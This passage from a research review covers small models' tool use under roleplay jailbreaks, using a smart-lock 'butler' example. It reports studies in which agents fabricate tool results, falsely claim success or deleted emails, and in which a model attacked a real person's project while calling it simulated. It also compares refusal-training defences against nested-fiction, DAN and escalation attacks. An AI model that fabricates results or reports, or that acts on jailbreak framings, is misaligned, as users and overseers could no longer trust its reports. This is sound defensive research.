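A judge model marked refusals in the two conditions without tools, while in the others the researchers checked the output for the harmful call. This difference could explain part of the drop when tools first appear, but not Llama 3.1 8B's further fall from 55.1% to 9.6%, because the scoring was the same in all the conditions with tools.

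The 9.6% figure does come from a single exchange. In a multi-turn test on a slightly different set of tasks, the same Llama ended 31.6% of the tasks with a refusal, compared with 7.5% in a single turn. Even when it used the harmful tool over several turns, it met all of the benchmark's criteria for completing the task only 5.9% of the time, compared with 52.8% for the 8-billion-parameter Qwen3.

In a smaller experiment closer to the household's problem, Rodríguez and colleagues wrote 250 scenarios in which the system message forbade the model to send private information to unauthorised people. As with the front door, the action was ordinary and only the recipient made it wrong. When the researchers told the models to send the message instead of asking for a prose answer, refusals fell from 99.6% to 0.4% in the smaller Llama and from 86.4% to zero in the smaller Qwen3, but only from 56.4%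 to 48.4% in the 12-billion-parameter Gemma 4.

### Recognising harm without refusing

In the models Rodríguez and colleagues tested, hidden states still carried information about whether a request was harmful when the prompt included tools. This suggests that the failure to refuse is not caused by losing that information. The researchers computed a harmfulness direction from each model's hidden states in chat, then applied it to prompts with tools. When they paired a random harmful tool prompt with a random harmless one, the harmful prompt scored higher along the chat direction 76% to 91% of the time, depending on the model.

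The link between that information and refusal had changed. For each model, Rodríguez and colleagues plotted the probability of refusing against the harm score and took the score where it passed 50% as the threshold. In chat, the threshold was below the scores of all the harmful requests in five of the eight models. With tools, it rose into the range of those scores in every model.

Suppose three harmful requests have harm scores of 3, 5 and 8. A model that refuses everything above 2 refuses all three. If tools raise the threshold to 6, it refuses only the request that scores 8, even though the scores haven't changed. The real data follow this pattern. Refusal rates were 43 to 98 percentage points lower with tools than in chat for the third of requests with the lowest harm scores, and the difference was smaller for the requests with the highest scores.

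A rule about guests could be especially vulnerable to a higher threshold. Unlocking a door is much less alarming than most of the tasks in AgentHarm, so it would probably get a low harm score, though nobody has measured harm scores for requests like the guest's.

The harm score may also partly measure the model's tendency to refuse. Rodríguez and colleagues read the score from the hidden state just before the reply begins. Zhao and colleagues had found that the state at that point mainly reflects whether a model will refuse. The directions for harm and refusal were also closely aligned in the new study. A raised threshold therefore describes the behaviour well, but it is weaker evidence that the model makes a separate judgement about harm and then disregards it.

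If tools leave refusals closer to the threshold, those refusals should be easier to break. Rodríguez and colleagues tried an automated attack on requests that each model refused both in chat and with tools. With the same amount of compute in both settings, the attack broke 83% of the smaller Llama's refusals with tools and none of its refusals in chat. They used only 8 to 12 requests per model, but refusals with tools broke more easily in all seven models.

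Gupta and colleagues found that tools weakened activity along the refusal direction in four of their five models. Restoring it to its chat level stopped only 24% of Qwen3's unsafe calls and 20% of Mistral's, mostly because the model then made no call at all. About nine in ten of the calls these models still made were unsafe. A weaker refusal signal is therefore part of the explanation, but strengthening it mainly makes a model call tools less often.

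### Written refusals alongside calls in smaller models

The best evidence on small models comes from a simple retrieval task. In *Before Retrieval Begins*, Nawal, Baser and Gurusamy (2026) gave seven models with 3 to 12 billion parameters a single tool that fetched the text of a web page. Each of 296 harmful requests came with the address of a page that would help fulfil it. A judge model scored the final answers for harm.

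In 33.6% of the cases where a model fetched the page for a harmful request, it also wrote a refusal in the same turn. It had not yet seen the page, so these cases cannot be explained as looking something up and then declining to share it. The share varied widely between models:

| Model | Fetched the page | Fetches with a written refusal | Harmful answer after fetching | Harmful answer without fetching | All harmful answers |
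|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2, 3 billion parameters | 64.2% | 23.7% | 32.8% | 0.0% | 32.8% |
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion | 70.3% | 11.5% | 42.2% | 0.0% | 42.2% |
| Granite 3.1, 8 billion | 44.3% | 27.5% | 30.4% | 12.2% | 42.6% |
| Qwen2.5, 7 billion | 69.6% | 43.2% | 54.4% | 1.4% | 55.7% |
| Mistral, 7 billion | 7.8% | 0.0% | 7.8% | 59.5% | 67.2% |
| Hermes 3, 8 billion | 84.5% | 44.0% | 64.9% | 4.7% | 69.6% |
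| Mistral Nemo, 12 billion | 89.9% | 46.6% | 78.0% | 0.7% | 78.7% |

The second column of figures is a share of the fetches, and the others are shares of all harmful requests. Fetching a page does no harm by itself, unlike opening a door, so the columns on harmful answers matter more here than the number of calls.

The two Llama models' harm figures depend heavily on the cut-off for counting an answer as harmful. The judge scored answers from 1 to 5 and counted a 3 or higher as harmful, even though the scale describes a 3 as not glaringly inappropriate. Raising the cut-off to 4 lowers the share of fetches that led to harmful answers from 51.1% to 17.9% for the 3-billion-parameter Llama, from 60.1% to 24.0% for the 8-billion-parameter Llama, and from 78.2% to 69.4% for Qwen2.5.

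Nawal and colleagues also tested how closely a model's written refusals are linked to its tool calls. They strengthened the refusal direction inside each model and compared the effect with that of a random direction. Strengthening the refusal direction lowered the rate of fetching by 71.4 percentage points in Mistral Nemo but raised it by 11.9 points in Qwen2.5, so it does not always reduce tool calls.

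### Harm without a tool call

A test that counted only tool calls would rank Mistral 7B as by far the safest of the seven models. It fetched the page for just 23 of the 296 harmful requests. But it often answered the others from what it had learned in training, and 64.5% of those answers were harmful. Nawal and colleagues therefore add up both routes:

P(harm) = P(call) × P(harm | call) + P(no call) × P(harm | no call)

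Mistral fetched the page 7.8% of the time, and every answer after a fetch was harmful. When it didn't fetch the page, 64.5% of its answers were harmful. The overall rate of harmful answers is therefore 0.078 × 1.00 + 0.922 × 0.645, or about 67%. Counting only the harmful answers that followed a fetch would give 7.8%. Mistral was able to use the tool, since it fetched the page for 95.3% of requests that only asked for a summary.

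How much the second route matters depends on the task. The hub's model cannot unlock a door through text alone. But if its context contains an entry code, it can tell the guest the code without making a tool call, and a test that checks only whether the model unlocked the door would record this as safe.

### What the call decision responds to

Nawal and colleagues rewrote 147 of the harmful requests to find out which part of a request affects whether a model calls the tool. Replacing the requested action with a neutral one, such as "describe", raised the fetch rate by an average of 19 percentage points. Replacing the harmful topic raised it by 8 points, and removing details about how specific the answer should be raised it by 7. The action had the largest effect in six of the seven models. In Mistral 7B, replacing the action slightly lowered the fetch rate.

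This behaviour is partly sensible, because a request with a neutral action is less harmful. The rewriting changed the words as well as the meaning, so the models may also have been responding to particular verbs. Either way, the result suggests a difficulty with the butler story. The guest never asks the model to unlock the real door, so the request lacks the part that had the largest effect on these models' calls. Nawal and colleagues did not test fictional requests, and their result for a page-fetching tool may not apply to a lock.

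They did test warnings, which are the cheapest defence available to someone who cannot retrain a model. They added a safety warning to the system message and a line to the tool's description discouraging unsafe use. These are the rates of fetching for harmful requests in the six models with complete results:

| Model | No warning | Both warnings |
|---|---|---|
| Hermes 3, 8 billion parameters | 78.7% | 42.9% |
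| Llama 3.2, 3 billion | 61.5% | 42.9% |
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion | 81.1% | 64.9% |
| Granite 3.1, 8 billion | 41.2% | 30.4% |
| Mistral, 7 billion | 12.5% | 6.1% |
| Qwen2.5, 7 billion | 69.6% | 72.0% |

The average fell from 57.4% to 43.2%. Qwen2.5 fetched slightly more pages with the warnings. The table counts only calls, so it cannot show whether the warnings made the final answers safer. Mistral's rate halved, but most of its harmful answers had never involved a call.

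## When the model imitates an action in text

A model may write as if it had made a tool call when it hasn't. In the butler example, such a reply leaves the front door as it was, but people may believe the reply, and some software may treat part of it as a command.

A model can make a real call that the software executes, imitate a call in text, or narrate the action in prose. It can also invent a result, such as a reading from the lock's sensor, and present it as a tool's output.

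Suppose the hub's model writes that the butler presses a brass button, adds a line of JSON that names the lock function and gives the front door as its argument, and then says the front door is now unlocked. If the software treats the whole reply as text, the door stays locked. The reply is then harmless fiction if a guest asked for a story, but a false report if a resident standing outside asked for the door to open. If the software picks out the line of JSON and runs it, the door opens, even if the model was only telling a story.

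### How the parser decides what counts as a call

The parser determines which of these happens, and parsers differ. LM Studio, a program for running models on one's own computer, returns a reply as ordinary text if it finds no correctly formatted call. Its guide, *Tool Use*, warns that smaller models may format calls badly. Ollama, which runs the household's model, can also miss calls. In *AGIBenchmark* (2026), a test of AI agents, 64 episodes with one model ended because Ollama found no tool call in the reply. In 60 of them, the reply was a tool call, often incomplete, in a format that this version of Ollama did not recognise. The same model wrote calls that Ollama could read in 202 of its 277 replies. A test that counted only recognised calls would treat those 60 replies as decisions not to act.

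Other developers make the parser more lenient so that fewer calls get lost. *PDE-Agents* (2026), which describes a system for physics simulations, reports that Qwen2.5-Coder models put their calls in the ordinary text of the reply. The system's parser first tries to read the whole reply as JSON. If that fails, it looks inside code blocks, then takes the first passage in curly brackets, and finally tries to repair JSON that breaks off. This is sensible in a system that never writes fiction, but in the household, the search for curly brackets could turn the butler's prop into an unlock command. The *Tool Calling* guide for vLLM, a common program for serving models, describes a parser that similarly accepts bare JSON lists and JSON in code blocks. Nobody seems to have measured how often a story triggers parsers like these.

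According to Liquid AI's *function calling* guide, switching off tool parsing makes the software return a call as text instead of as a structured tool call. vLLM's "none" setting prevents the model from making any calls, which would suit an assistant that only plays characters. Its "required" setting forces at least one call in every reply, so a model cannot decline by making no call.

When a tool call is missing, the finished response usually doesn't show whether the model or the parser is at fault. NVIDIA's *Troubleshooting Tool Calls* therefore advises developers to capture the model's raw output. Safety tests need the raw output too, because text that one parser treats as a harmless imitation of a call may be executed as a forbidden call under another.

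### Reporting results from tools that never ran

Gurram (2026), in *Measuring What Tool-Using LLM Agents Actually Do*, gave 13 models ordinary tasks with simulated weather, calendar, medical and shopping tools. A run counted as fabricated tool use if no tool had returned anything and the final answer still stated a result or claimed an action. The rate ranged from zero for GPT-4o and the 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 to 42.5% for Hermes 3, an 8-billion-parameter model based on Llama 3.1. These are the figures for the four open-weight models, with 200 runs each:

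| Model | Runs with a tool call | Runs with fabricated tool use |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5, 3 billion parameters | 70.0% | 6.5% |
| Qwen2.5, 7 billion | 99.5% | 0.0% |
| Hermes 3, 8 billion | 37.0% | 42.5% |
| Qwen2.5, 14 billion | 61.0% | 17.0% |

The true rates are probably higher, since the rule for detecting fabrication missed about a third of the cases that a judge model flagged. In these runs, the experiment also replaced one argument in the model's first call with a wrong value. This replacement cannot explain the fabrication, because a run without a call had no argument to replace.

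The software around the models caused much of the problem. A model was supposed to write an action, wait for the result and then write a final answer, but nothing made it stop after the action. If a reply contained both an action and a final answer, the software accepted the answer and never ran the action. This happened in 462 of the 469 runs in which the commercial models made no tool call. According to a judge model, the answer reported a made-up result or action in 272 of the 469 runs.

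This explanation is less certain for the open-weight models because their step-by-step logs no longer exist. But the results for Qwen2.5 with 14 billion parameters support it, since the model issued calls in 61% of runs with this software and in 93.5% through its native function-calling interface. The fabrication rates therefore measure a model and its software together, and Hermes 3 might do much better in another system. Gurram suggests making the model stop after each action, or rejecting a final answer that follows an action the software has not run.

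The simulated tools don't seem to cause the fabrication. In a separate trial with four OpenAI models, the fabrication rate was 13.8% with simulated tools and 11.6% with real ones.

Fabricated tool results can easily be mistaken for success. Gemini 2.0 Flash scored 63.4% when a program looked for matching words in its answers, but only 5.6% when a second program checked its tool calls and their results. Eight replies that described plausible results also fooled most of the human annotators, although no tool had run. In an earlier analysis, the same model had seemed to reject 95% of the planted errors because it ran almost no calls that an error could affect. A model that only imitates calls could seem resistant to a roleplay jailbreak for the same reason.

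Some small models seem to skip necessary tools more often. In *Stalled, Biased, and Confused*, Riddell, Riddell and colleagues (2026) had models diagnose faults in cloud software. In one workflow, the 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 used its tools to explore the system in only 23.4% of runs, while the other models averaged about 94.5%. One recurring failure was treating assumed tool outputs as facts.

Removing a tool does not necessarily prevent false reports either. Without the lock tool, a model cannot open the door, but it may still claim that it did. *Do Agents Know What They Can't Do?* (2026) found that models often carried on with tasks when the necessary tools were missing, and that the 9-billion-parameter Qwen3.5 did so most often. In 91 of 100 such cases checked by hand, the model gave a final answer without calling any required tool, perhaps because it had memorised the answer in training.

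### When a tool returns nothing useful

A model can also invent a result after making a real tool call. In *Fabrication After Tool Failure*, Sethi, Kenzhebayev and colleagues (2026) forced Gemini 2.5 Flash to look up values such as an account balance, then gave it an unusable result. They counted a reply as dishonest if it presented a value without a warning or gave a false reason for declining. When the system message told the model to base its answer on the tool's value, 14.1% of replies in the main set of 688 cases were dishonest.

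The model's honesty depended almost entirely on whether the result was labelled as a failure. Under this system message, none of the replies were dishonest when the tool reported an error, but 45.3% were when it reported success and replaced the value with a redaction mark. If the battery in the household's lock dies and the software returns an explicit error, the model will probably pass it on. If the software instead returns "ok" with an unreadable status, the model may tell a resident that the door is locked.

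Sethi and colleagues then compared several instructions:

| Instruction in the system message | Dishonest replies |
|---|---|
| Base the answer on the tool's value | 14.1% |
| The same, plus an instruction to verify the result | 6.5% |
| Verify the result, without the original instruction | 4.5% |
| The original instruction, plus a status line reading OK or FAILED before the answer | 0.9% |

They say the status line works because it gives the model something to do other than answer. The instruction also lists most of the benchmark's failure types, such as empty results and unreadable text, which may explain part of the improvement. It also helped with the standard prompts of three agent frameworks, though 3.6% to 6.1% of replies were still dishonest. Every result in the benchmark was unusable, so the tests don't measure how often the instruction would make a model reject a good one. An instruction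 to verify results also lowered fabrication in three other models, including the 20-billion-parameter gpt-oss, although one of the decreases could be due to chance.

In longer tasks, models sometimes falsely claim success even after an explicit error. In *AgentDecept* (2026), which tests agents under pressure, GLM 5.3 FlashX got authentication errors while trying to return an online purchase, then invented tool outputs and return numbers and claimed success. Gemini 3.1 Pro reported deleting a set of emails, though it had run out of queries and deleted none.

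Users run into the same problem. *Babysitting AI Agents* (2026) classifies failures that people described online. In 679 of the reports (10.3%), an agent misrepresented what it had done. People mostly post when something goes wrong, so this is not the rate in ordinary use. Such claims are easy to check if the software keeps a log. *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author* (2026) describes a coding agent that reported that all tests had passed, when its log showed only searches through the test files. *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (2026) points out that an agent already has these records in its context when it writes a false report.

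### Whether roleplay makes imitation more likely

All these studies measured ordinary tasks, not roleplay. There appears to be no published test of whether a roleplay framing makes imitated calls, narrated actions or invented results more common. Narrated actions probably would increase, since a story about a butler would normally include them. It is not known whether the model would then also give residents false reports about the real door.

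The closest evidence comes from a competition for game characters that can use tools. In *Talk Less, Call Right*, Ruangtanusak, Taveekitworachai and Pipatanakul (2025) used GPT-4o-mini to play the characters. In a sample of 13 turns, the model missed six tool calls, and in five turns it spoke in character before making the call it should have made first. In one example, a player asked to join a quest and the character replied "Great! You are accepted", but the model made no tool call. The sample is tiny and there was no comparison without a character, so the persona may not have caused these errors.

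Ruangtanusak and colleagues improved the characters' tool use with a set of rules, one of which required the model to make the tool call before saying anything. The score for tasks involving tools rose from 0.442 to 0.531, and the score for conversation barely changed. This is a clear improvement in a game, but in the household the same rule could turn a harmless narrated unlocking into a real one. Developers who make characters better at using tools therefore also need to test how those characters respond to forbidden requests.

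A direct test would need to keep the tool descriptions the same with and without the character. In *Prompt Sensitivity in Tool-Augmented Model Comparisons* (2026), Phi-4, a 14-billion-parameter model, called a tool in 45%, 92% or 77% of episodes, depending on which of three tool descriptions it received. Changes that large could easily hide the character's effect or be mistaken for it.

The reverse error is to mistake a real environment for a simulation and act in it. During a UK government cybersecurity test in July 2026, Anthropic's Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real person's software project while describing that person as simulated. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's Behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) recreated the situation without internet access. The model continued the attack in every run, even after they had added 16 pieces of information to its notes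 indicating that the target was real. Anthropic has disclosed similar incidents of its own, and others have involved models from OpenAI, Meta and Google. These incidents all involved frontier models, so they are not evidence of how often a small model on a home hub would make the same mistake.

### Labels and consequences

*HINTBench* (2026), a benchmark of risky behaviour by agents, has a useful scoring rule, which is to label an action and the later report of it separately. A reply about the front door may therefore need two labels, one for the action and one for the report. The scorer can identify a false claim in the reply only by checking it against the log of calls and the actual state of the lock.

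| What the reply and the log contain | Label | Actual consequence |
|---|---|---|
| The model declines, and there is no unlock call | Refusal | The door stays locked |
| The butler opens a door in a scene that the guest understands as fiction | Harmless fiction | The real door stays locked |
| The model tells a resident that it has locked the door, but there is no call | Narrated action and false report | The lock does not change, and the resident may leave the house open |
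| The reply contains text that looks like an unlock call, and the parser leaves it as text | Imitated call | The door stays locked, but might open with a more lenient parser |
| The model gives a lock status that no tool returned | Invented result | The lock does not change, and a resident may rely on the wrong status |
| The model makes an unlock call for a guest, and the software blocks it | Attempted forbidden call | The door stays locked because of the software |
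| The model makes an unlock call for a guest, and the software runs it | Executed forbidden call | The door unlocks |
| A lenient parser finds an unlock call in the guest's story, and the software runs it | Executed forbidden call | The door unlocks, although the text may have been meant as fiction |
| The software runs an unlock call for a guest, while the prose describes it as a simulation | Executed forbidden call and false report | The door unlocks, and someone who reads only the prose will not know |

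## Training small models to refuse under roleplay

A developer can train the household's model to keep refusing harmful requests when a guest asks it to play a butler. The owner could do this too, because the weights are open. The training data usually combine harmful requests answered with refusals and harmless requests answered helpfully, since a model trained only on refusals may start to refuse everything. Training methods differ in how they present the harmful requests and in what they optimise.

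| Method | Training data | What the training optimises |
|---|---|---|
| Plain refusal examples | Harmful requests with written refusals | The probability of the refusal |
| Paired framings | The same harmful request asked plainly and inside a jailbreak | The same refusal for both versions |
| Safety-aware preference pairs | A harmful request with a safe and an unsafe answer | The safe answer's lead over the unsafe one |
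| Adversarial training | Jailbreaks that a search program keeps updating against the model | Refusal of the latest jailbreaks |
| Safety reasoning | Requests with written reasoning about whether to help, then an answer | The probability of the reasoning and the answer |

Plain refusal examples use the ordinary loss for supervised fine-tuning. For a request x and a refusal made of the tokens y₁ to yₙ, it is

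−[ log p(y₁ | x) + log p(y₂ | x, y₁) + … + log p(yₙ | x, y₁, …, yₙ₋₁) ]

where p is the probability that the model gives each token after the request and the earlier tokens. Suppose a refusal has three tokens and the model currently gives them probabilities of 0.1, 0.8 and 0.9. The three terms are 2.30, 0.22 and 0.11, so the first token supplies almost 90% of the loss.

Preference pairs use the same DPO loss as training for helpfulness, with a refusal r as the preferred answer and a harmful answer h as the rejected one:

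−log σ(βm), where m = log [π(r|x) / π₀(r|x)] − log [π(h|x) / π₀(h|x)]

At the start of training, the model is identical to its reference copy, so the margin m is 0. If training doubles the refusal's probability and halves the harmful answer's, m rises to about 1.39. But m also reaches 1.39 if the refusal's probability halves and the harmful answer's falls to an eighth of its starting value. DPO can therefore increase the margin without making the refusal more likely. When both answers become less likely, the probability they lose goes to other answers, which may be unsafe.

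### Safety in the first few words

Refusals tend to open in a few standard ways, and once a model has begun one, the rest follows easily. In the three-token example, training would mostly affect the opening. *sudoLLM* (Saha, Chaturvedi and colleagues, 2025) summarises research by Xiangyu Qi and colleagues on a weakness of this kind, called shallow safety alignment, in which safe behaviour depends on the first few tokens of the answer. Changing only their probabilities can make an unsafe model look safe.

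A roleplay framing can raise a model's rate of harmful help just by making it less likely to open with a refusal. Suppose a model opens with a refusal 95% of the time when asked plainly for harmful help. It gives that help after 1% of those openings and 90% of its other openings, so its overall rate of harmful help is 0.95 × 0.01 + 0.05 × 0.90, or about 5%. If a roleplay framing cuts refusing openings to 20%, the rate rises to 0.20 × 0.01 + 0.80 × 0.90, or about 72%, even though the model continues each kind of opening exactly as before. If the model had learned to refuse more often after starting to comply, so that only 30% of the other openings led to harmful help, the rate under the same framing would be about 24%.

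Response rules may work partly this way, because a rule about speaking in character most directly affects the first words of the response. This would be consistent with the component study, where response rules raised harmful compliance more than any other single component, though there are other possible explanations. A model can also begin with a refusal and then comply, as the small models trained with DPO for general helpfulness often did.

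Developers can try to make safe behavior last beyond the start of an answer by training on answers that begin to comply and then break off. Other methods work on hidden states instead of text. Circuit breakers redirect the hidden states that accompany harmful content, which should disrupt a harmful answer even after it has started. Latent adversarial training disturbs the hidden states during training so that the model learns to answer safely anyway.

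### Results against nested fiction

*HARC* compares several training methods on Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B. The researchers attacked the trained models with nested fiction and three other jailbreaks. They also measured over-refusal, partly with XSTest, which includes harmless questions that sound dangerous. RepBend, like circuit breakers, changes the internal states associated with harmful content.

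| Further training | Llama: nested fiction succeeds | Llama: over-refusal | Qwen: nested fiction succeeds | Qwen: over-refusal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 24.5% | 10.9% | 63.7% | 9.1% |
| Plain refusal examples | 9.0% | 23.9% | 9.0% | 33.9% |
| DPO with safety pairs | 3.5% | 48.8% | 15.7% | 16.5% |
| Circuit breakers | 5.2% | 11.3% | 64.7% | 5.7% |
| RepBend | 0.0% | 87.8% | 0.3% | 100.0% |
| HARC | 1.0% | 3.5% | 1.0% | 2.6% |
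| HARC and DPO | 0.0% | 10.0% | 23.0% | 5.7% |

Training on plain refusal examples makes both models much more resistant to nested fiction, especially Qwen, but they then refuse far more harmless questions. The training also made them more vulnerable to harmful requests disguised as computer code. Compared with the original models, the success rate of this jailbreak rose from 35.0% to 45.5% in Llama and from 41.7% to 50.5% in Qwen.

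The table shows that a result from one model may not carry over to another. Circuit breakers cut the success rate of nested fiction by about four fifths in Llama but didn't reduce it in Qwen. Adding DPO to HARC stopped the last few successful attacks in Llama but raised the attack success rate in Qwen from 1.0% to 23.0%. We can't tell from the table whether preference pairs work better than plain refusals, because the two methods used different training data.

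Qwen trained with RepBend has nearly perfect resistance because it refuses indiscriminately, and it refused every harmless question in the test. Its instruction-following score on IFEval fell from 53.6% to 0.4%. Its general-knowledge score on MMLU barely moved (76.3% against 76.4%), so a developer who checked only MMLU would have missed that the model had become useless.

### Linking recognition of harm to refusal

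HARC is the closest of these methods to a defence designed around roleplay. It builds on the finding that, under DAN prompts, the refusal signal weakens while the harmfulness signal stays strong. The training is meant to link the two signals so that a prompt's framing cannot suppress one without the other.

At selected layers, the method measures the cosine similarity between the hidden state and the directions for harmfulness and refusal. Call these similarities a and b, and let k be the minimum that the training demands. For a harmful request, the loss is

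max(0, k − a) + max(0, k − b)

If k is 0.5 and a framed request gives a = 0.7 and b = 0.1, the first term is 0 and the second is 0.4, so training pushes up only the refusal signal. For a harmless request, the loss is max(0, a) + max(0, b), which pushes down either signal if it is positive. A matching loss covers the first 32 tokens of the reply, in case the model detects the harm only after it starts to answer. HARC also trains on written refusals and penalises drift from the original model on harmless requests.

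The table's results are strong, and the average score on five capability tests hardly changed in either model. The evidence that the link between the two signals produces these results is weaker. The model trained on plain refusals had the same data but no penalty for drift, so that penalty could account for much of the difference in over-refusal. The researchers also applied the loss at only the prompt or only the reply. Either version reduced harmful answers about as much overall as the full method, and combining them mainly helped to limit over-refusal.

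The results are also limited as evidence about roleplay, since nested fiction is the only one of the four jailbreaks built around a story. For DAN, the researchers examined the hidden states, which training moved towards those of plain harmful requests. They did not test attacks designed with knowledge of the method. Someone with the weights can undo the training with about 160 harmful examples, but a guest who can only talk to the hub does not have that access. Requests disguised as code still succeeded 29% of the time in Llama and 34% in Qwen, probably because they activate neither signal enough for the training to strengthen it.

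### Pairing a request with its roleplay version

Another approach trains the model to refuse a harmful request however it is framed. *On-Policy Consistency Training Improves LLM Safety with Minimal Capability Degradation* (2026) describes training on 100 harmful requests from HarmBench, each paired with a jailbroken version. The model's response to the plain request serves as the teacher, and the model in training learns to give the same refusal to the jailbroken version. The test uses 100 other requests in the same format, so it is a fair check on new requests but a weaker one on new kinds of framing.

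This method is weak for poorly trained small models because it only extends to roleplay the behaviour a model already shows when asked plainly. Qwen2.5-3B refused nearly all plain requests in the smaller survey, so consistency training could teach it to refuse them in roleplay too. TinyLlama answered most of them, and the same training would mostly teach it to keep answering in roleplay. A model like TinyLlama needs training to refuse plain requests first.

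Harmless roleplay matters as much as harmful roleplay in the training data. If every story ends with a refusal, the model can lower its loss by refusing stories. A better set would place harmful and harmless requests inside the same fiction. In the household, the model would learn to decline when the guest wants the butler to let a visitor in, and to play along when the guest wants him to describe the hall or take the visitor's hat. The component study used matched requests of this kind to measure hidden states, and the same design would suit training. HARC takes its harmless requests from ordinary chats, and the consistency data contain only harmful pairs, so neither teaches this contrast directly.

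Refusal training can fail to carry over to questions that look different from those used in training. Saha and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o to answer medical and legal questions for authorised users and refuse them for everyone else. On new questions from the patient forum used in training, the model refused unauthorised users every time. On medical exam questions, which covered the same topic but looked different, it refused unauthorised users only 1.0% of the time.

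A 7-billion-parameter model then rewrote every question with slightly different vocabulary depending on the user's access rights. GPT-4o learned to use this hidden cue and refused all the exam questions from unauthorised users, while the smaller GPT-4.1-mini refused 63.8%. GPT-4o also wrongly refused about 15% of authorised users' questions on one legal benchmark. The experiment involved neither roleplay nor small target models, but it raises the concern that a model trained to refuse unauthorised users' plain questions may not refuse when they ask for a story.

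### Training against an attack that changes

Adversarial training generates new jailbreaks as the model improves. R2D2, one version of this method, alternates between updating a pool of attacks against the current model and training the model to refuse them. Its training attacks combine a hand-written template with a string of characters that a search program optimises. Wang and colleagues applied R2D2 to three weakly tuned models: the 500-million-parameter and 4-billion-parameter versions of H2O-Danube3, and the 1.6-billion-parameter StableLM 2 chat model.

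| Attack | Average success before | Average success after |
|---|---|---|
| All 12 methods, including plain requests | 58% | 10% |
| The attack used in training | 49% | 0% |
| Automatically rewritten templates (AutoDAN) | 52% | Near 0% |
| Repeated rewriting by another model (PAIR) | 81% | 21% |
| Persuasive rewriting (PAP) | 50% | 19% |
| Gradual escalation over several turns (Crescendo) | 43% | Almost unchanged |

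The drop in average attack success from 58% to 10% makes the defence look broader than it is. Six of the 12 methods add an optimised string, as the attack used in training did, and these pull the average down. Rewritten and persuasive requests still succeed about a fifth of the time, though this is much less often than before training.

The AutoDAN result is encouraging for roleplay because it suggests that the training carries over to other long templates. But training on single prompts seems to offer little protection against slow escalation, which makes the Crescendo result worrying. Fiction lends itself to this kind of attack, since a guest could spend several turns on the butler's household before any visitor reaches the door.

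It is unknown how much of the improvement came from the changing attacks. The three models had answered between 49% and 76% of plain harmful requests, so almost any refusal training might have helped them. The survey did not include a comparison with the same models trained on plain refusal examples. It also included only harmful questions, so some of the improvement could come from a general tendency to refuse.

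### Reasoning about the request first

Training on safety reasoning uses the same supervised loss, but the example answers start with reasoning about whether the request is acceptable. This gives the model many tokens in which to detect a problem before it begins its reply, so less depends on the reply's first word. The two 1.5-billion-parameter models distilled with safety reasoning had low attack rates, which shows that this can work in very small models.

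Training a model to reason helps it refuse only if the reasoning is about safety. *Self-Jailbreaking* (2025) examines s1.1-7B, a Qwen model fine-tuned to reason about mathematics. On an internal measure of compliance with harmful requests, s1.1-7B scored strongly positive, while the original Qwen model scored strongly negative. In one example, the model's reasoning mentioned the ethical problem early on. About fifteen sentences later, the internal signal for harm had weakened and the signal for compliance had grown, and the model went on to give a harmful answer.

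A roleplay framing could contribute to the same kind of drift, because it gives the model a reason to comply. A model might reason that the butler is fictional and conclude that opening the door is harmless. The component study is consistent with this, since step-by-step reasoning barely reduced Qwen3's harmful answers under professional roles. Examples of safety reasoning would probably need to show the model rejecting such excuses when the request is harmful and accepting them when it is harmless.

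### When later training wears refusals down

Refusals can also weaken after safety training ends. An owner might fine-tune the hub's model on household commands, with no harmful examples, and end up with a model that is easier to jailbreak. In *Objective Matters*, Vennemeyer, Pandey and colleagues (2026) studied whether the training objective affects this risk. They fine-tuned the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 on mathematics, engineering, law and cybersecurity, using 25,000 to 800,000 tokens.

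They then tried five jailbreaks, including DAN and a short roleplay prompt. The other three change the opening, format or language of the answer. These are the average success rates over all five jailbreaks and all amounts of training:

| Objective | How it trains | After mathematics | After the other three subjects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning | Raises the probability of the correct answer | 8.5% | 11.9–12.4% |
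| DPO | Raises the better answer relative to an unsafe or worse one | 9.1% | 10.9–12.3% |
| ORPO | Combines supervised fine-tuning with a preference term | 6.8% | 11.5–11.9% |
| KL regularisation | Adds a penalty for drifting from the original model | 11.5% | 11.0–12.0% |
| Inoculation prompting | Explicitly requests bad behaviour in half the training prompts | 10.1% | 11.2–12.4% |
| Conditional fine-tuning | Adds a control marker, such as one for safe answers, to each prompt | 9.5% | 10.8–12.3% |

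Vennemeyer and colleagues conclude that the training objective has little effect on safety in short training runs but becomes a main influence in longer ones. In their view, supervised fine-tuning and DPO weaken safety most, while ORPO and KL regularisation limit the damage. The results after training on mathematics partly support this, since DAN succeeded most often against the models trained with supervised fine-tuning and DPO, and least often against the one trained with ORPO.

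The averages support the conclusion much less strongly. Each is uncertain by 1 to 2 percentage points, so the objectives are indistinguishable in the three subjects other than mathematics. Averaging over short and long runs could hide a difference that appears late, but it would not easily explain why KL regularisation has a clearly higher rate than supervised fine-tuning after training on mathematics, which is the opposite of what the conclusion implies. The penalty for drift had a weight of only 0.001, which may have been too small to have much effect.

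The comparison also varies the training data along with the objective. DPO and ORPO used unsafe answers as examples to avoid, which gave them safety information that supervised fine-tuning lacked. The study's DPO formula also omits the reference copy of the model, which normally limits how far training moves the model from its starting point, so the result may not apply to standard DPO.

ORPO's advantage could also come with worse maths performance. After fine-tuning on 800,000 tokens of mathematics, jailbreaks succeeded 8.7% of the time against models trained with ORPO, which solved 60.0% of the maths problems. With inoculation prompting, jailbreaks succeeded 9.3% of the time and the models solved 73.5% of the problems. The researchers repeated the experiment on other models, including Gemma 2 with 2 billion parameters and Qwen3 with 4 billion. After 25,000 tokens, the results depended mainly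 on the model, and differences between training objectives began to appear only in longer runs. An owner with a small set of household commands is probably better off choosing a resistant model and retesting it after fine-tuning than looking for the safest objective.

### Reminders, guard models and altered prompts

Many people who run a small model cannot retrain it, so both surveys also tested defences that don't require retraining. The simplest is a safety reminder, which adds instructions to behave responsibly before and after the user's request. In the larger survey, reminders lowered the average attack success rate by at most 16%, though that average combines two very different groups.

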